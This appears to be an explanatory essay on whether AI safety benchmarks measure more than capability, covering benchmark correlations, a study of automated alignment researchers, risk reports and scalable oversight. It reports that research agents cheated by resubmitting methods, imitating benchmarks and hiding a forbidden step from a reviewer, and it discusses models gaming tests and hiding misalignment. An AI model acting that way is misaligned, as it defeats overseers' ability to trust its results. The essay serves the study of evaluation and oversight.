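Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

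For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81.2% |
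| MT-Bench | Good conversation, according to an AI judge | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the model's answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people from different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
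| WMDP, biology | Little knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The results were mostly similar when the researchers replaced the capability score with the amount of computation used to train each model, so the findings do not depend heavily on the choice of 12 tests. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

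### Benchmarks for scalable oversight

Ren and colleagues examined two scalable oversight benchmarks, QuALITY and GPQA. GPQA's difficult questions were meant to allow realistic oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks measure capability, and that many methods developed with them are repackaged ways of getting better answers.

The correlations support the conclusion about the benchmarks more than the one about the methods. They show that more capable models answer more of these questions correctly, as expected. But an oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure something else. Khan and colleagues held debates about stories from QuALITY and measured how often a judge who had not read the passage chose the right answer. A debater's own ability to answer the questions doesn't determine whether it can mislead that judge.

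The criticism applies fully when the only evidence for an oversight method is that a model scores higher. Ren and colleagues observe that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe step-by-step feedback that improves a model's performance in mathematics. The best-known process supervision experiment fits that description, because its main result was the share of problems with a correct final answer.

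### What the correlations leave open

A correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of a technique. Suppose a new training method raises every model's score on a safety benchmark by ten points and leaves capability unchanged. The models keep the same ranking, so if the benchmark's correlation with capability was 80%, it stays at 80%, even though the method worked. To find the effect of a technique, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

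Ren and colleagues provide a good illustration with the Brier score. It depends partly on calibration, which means that the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often it is right. For a group of answers given with the same confidence, a simple version of the score has two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, with the first term measuring miscalibration. A second model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is much better, at 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the calibration part had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score can still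 be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy may barely change.

Ren and colleagues argue that asking everyone to hold the model constant may not be enough, because such norms tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric, even though these results had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues prefer measures that exclude capability by design.

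Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would have no value because it would lack construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example from Anthropic. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would do well on a test of refusals, but it would not help a person who needs support.

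The sample is also too small to reliably separate "low" correlations from "moderate" ones at the 40% cutoff, although the high correlations are reliable enough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less information than 26 independent ones would.

The correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suspect that ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that confuse image classifiers, measured something distinct from ordinary image recognition in earlier models, but by 2024 the correlation between the two was 97.9%. They recommend rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. The language models they tested were openly available and dated from 2024 or earlier.

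They argue that safety researchers should leave problems that scale will solve and work on those that will persist. This advice is sensible if the trend continues. But scalable oversight concerns a failure that should appear when a model becomes too capable for people to check, and a trend among models that people can still check is poor evidence about what happens afterwards. Truthfulness, for example, may improve with capability while people can catch false answers, then stop improving when they can't.

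### Ten known failures, with the model held constant

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes much closer to separating safety from capability. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and invented facts. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the models they trained had between two and four billion parameters.

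Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then measured the result on three to five benchmarks for that problem. The agents could not use benchmark data or train the model to copy a stronger one.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one convenient benchmark and neglecting the others.

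The best methods closed between 26% of the distance, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The researchers added several checks to find out whether these gains were real:

| Check | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions | The model became safer only by becoming less capable |
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The method works only on the benchmarks it was tuned for |
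| Conversations in which Petri, an automated auditing tool, tries to provoke bad behaviour | The improvement disappears outside fixed test questions |
| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The method depends on one small model |

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems. The Petri audit is particularly good evidence because the researchers did not use its results to select any method. A method that had only taught a model the format of the benchmarks would probably have failed the audit.

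Chen and colleagues hold the model constant, which avoids the main weakness of comparing different models. However, their capability check disqualifies a method only if a capability score falls clearly below the original, so a method that made the model more capable would pass. Some of the gains could therefore come from better general ability, especially for problems such as invented facts. That seems unlikely to explain most of the gains, given half an hour of training and no stronger model to copy. The check could also miss a small decline. For example, a method would pass if the model's score fell from 60% to 57% and the margin of error was four points.

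The comparison with people is less informative because the agents could test and revise their ideas more than 150 times, while the people could not revise theirs at all. Experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. For deception, six of them closed 20% of the distance on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers who ran the study treat the result mainly as an argument for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and agents searching for methods.

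The agents sometimes cheated here as well. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 research sessions, and the researchers excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer.

### Why fixing known failures does not test oversight

Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks for them already exist. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let a researcher's mistakes pass unnoticed. In their experiment, they use a benchmark to determine whether a method worked, so nobody has to assess an answer that is too difficult for them to judge.

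One part of the study looks more like oversight of a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples.

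This result shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one when it has a reliable score to work with. But the scores came from the benchmarks, not from Sonnet 5's judgement. If Opus 4.8 had learned to deceive Sonnet 5 in ways the benchmarks did not cover, the scores would have stayed the same. The April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision was closer to the oversight problem because its training labels came from a weaker model.

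Benchmarks for known failures may also be less reliable for models that recognise a test. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them.

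Anthropic also acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The second gap could be important, because a model that has learned not to exploit its reward might relearn the habit as soon as exploitation earns it more reward.

### Low risk because of limited capability

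Besides mistaking greater capability for safety, people can make the reverse mistake of crediting alignment or oversight when a model is safe only because it cannot do much damage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Keeping these claims apart is useful because they can fail separately. A simple version of the calculation is:

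risk = chance of dangerous goals × chance that the model can act on them × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose these chances are 20%, 1% and 50%. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4%. The low figure for the older model was correct, but it came almost entirely from the model's limited capability, so it was not evidence of good alignment or oversight.

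In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

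The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review leaves open whether alignment techniques work. Low risk was likely whether or not the techniques had succeeded, so by the likelihood test, a finding of low risk should barely change anyone's confidence in them.

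When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it judged the risk to be very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the risk from the model people were using, but weaker evidence about alignment, because a misaligned model that lacked the ability to cause a major incident would have the same record.

A safety argument based on limited capability also has to be updated often. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic acknowledges in the Risk Report's limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that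 capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

The 2024 WMDP result is a smaller example of the same problem. The least capable models scored as the safest on that benchmark because they knew the least about dangerous subjects, not because anyone had made them safe. Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark resistant to safetywashing because a developer cannot raise the score by making a model more capable. That is true, but a developer could still present a weak model's ignorance as a safety achievement.

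### Practising on today's models

Some people argue that work which makes current models more useful deserves credit as a step towards the promised safety property, even if better performance is not that property itself. The most detailed argument is in Cotra (2021), *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's example is GPT-3, which had absorbed a lot of medical knowledge but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra argues that getting it to give its best advice, when its trainers had less medical knowledge than it did, would be practice for supervising much more capable systems.

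Cotra did not want to credit everything that makes a model useful, and gave some rough criteria:

- Researchers should start with a large existing model and draw out what it already knows. Making the model larger does not count.
- No simple program should be able to grade the task. Go does not qualify, because the rules determine who has won.
- People should be involved in the training, and the result should be useful to them.
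- The method should not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, and should not need much more human effort for a model 10 or 100 times bigger.

The main experimental design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability falls between those of two groups of people. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a model to translate into French. Fluent speakers of both languages would then judge how well they had done. In a reply to a comment, Cotra agreed that the experts should take no part in the training.

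These criteria are stricter than a demand for higher scores. Multi-agent debate would earn little credit because it doesn't involve a person supervising a model that knows more than they do. RLVR would earn little because a program grades the task. Sandwiching can also show clearly that a technique has failed, since the experts may find that the non-experts approved bad work.

A commenter on the post raised the most serious objection to the plan, that people may end up training models to produce work that looks good to them but isn't. The commenter compared this to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, working with a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries without finding a reliable solution. Cotra agreed that the danger is real, but thought attempts at sandwiching could lead to the new ideas needed to overcome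 it.

Sandwiching can reveal this failure as long as experts exist, so the objection does not rule it out as an experiment. The larger problem arises when a model surpasses all the experts. Cotra expected that methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of human skill would probably keep working just beyond the best human level. That is plausible for honest mistakes but much less certain for a model that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving, and Cotra conceded that the proposal was not designed for that case. The hope was that researchers would see milder forms of such behaviour first and learn from them.

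A successful sandwiching experiment therefore deserves credit for showing that non-experts can supervise a model at the tested gap in knowledge. How much more it shows depends on how many gaps the researchers test and whether they include models with an incentive to mislead.

### RLHF as a step towards harder oversight

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate and amplification proposals, also worked on RLHF. Cotra describes a 2020 project, led by Christiano and motivated by concern about the long-term risks of AI, that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the model's summaries to those the posters had written. But training too hard against the learned reward produced strange summaries, some repetitive or offensive.

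Christiano defended this kind of work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano argued that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from AI, and to train it on those evaluations. This approach will have problems when consequences are hard to evaluate. But many proposed remedies, including debate and recursive reward modelling, still involve training on human evaluations, so researchers need to know how to do that first.

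Later work partly supports this. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, and the 2026 debate experiments used reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts. Researchers could hardly have discovered how critics exploit a judge without first learning to train models on judgements.

The best objection is that a necessary first step can succeed without anyone taking the next one. RLHF makes chatbots better products, so companies have a good reason to develop it regardless of progress on the harder problem. Cotra noted that the 2020 summaries were better than the ones people had written but not really beyond what people could evaluate, and that going further seemed to have less commercial appeal. Impressive results might also attract more investment in larger models, which would leave less time to solve the problem. Cotra thought this concern had some merit but that the benefits outweighed it.

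Despite this objection, Christiano's argument is still a reason to do the research. It does not show that the success of RLHF is evidence that oversight works on tasks people cannot evaluate, and Christiano did not claim that it did. In the same essay, he warns against treating progress in RLHF as automatic progress in alignment.

### Whether safety and usefulness can be separated

A more radical defence of partial credit is that safety and usefulness are not separate. A model that misunderstands instructions is both less useful and more dangerous. In the example about suicide and self-harm, the unhelpful answer is also the unsafe one. Assistants that give good forecasts and reliable advice would also help people through a difficult transition to more advanced AI, which is one of the benefits Cotra expected from aligning current models.

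Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined. Capable models cause fewer accidents but could do more harm in the wrong hands, and people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model on human preferences can also make it more capable. They argue that researchers should measure how closely each safety property tracks capability instead of settling the matter by argument. Their results count against the strong claim that safety and usefulness are the same thing, because sycophancy became worse as models became more capable. Chen and colleagues also reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour while general ability stayed about the same, which would have been very difficult if that claim were true.

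Scalable oversight depends on capabilities such as finding bugs, exposing false arguments and recognising bad steps, and an overseer needs to get better at these as the model it oversees improves. A measure of oversight uncorrelated with capability would probably miss something important. So it would be a mistake to reject work on better critics as mere capability research.

Safety progress depends on whether the capability of overseers grows as fast as that of the opponents they have to keep in check. Engels and colleagues measured this by rating overseers and opponents separately. Researchers would need to repeat such measurements for each new generation of models.
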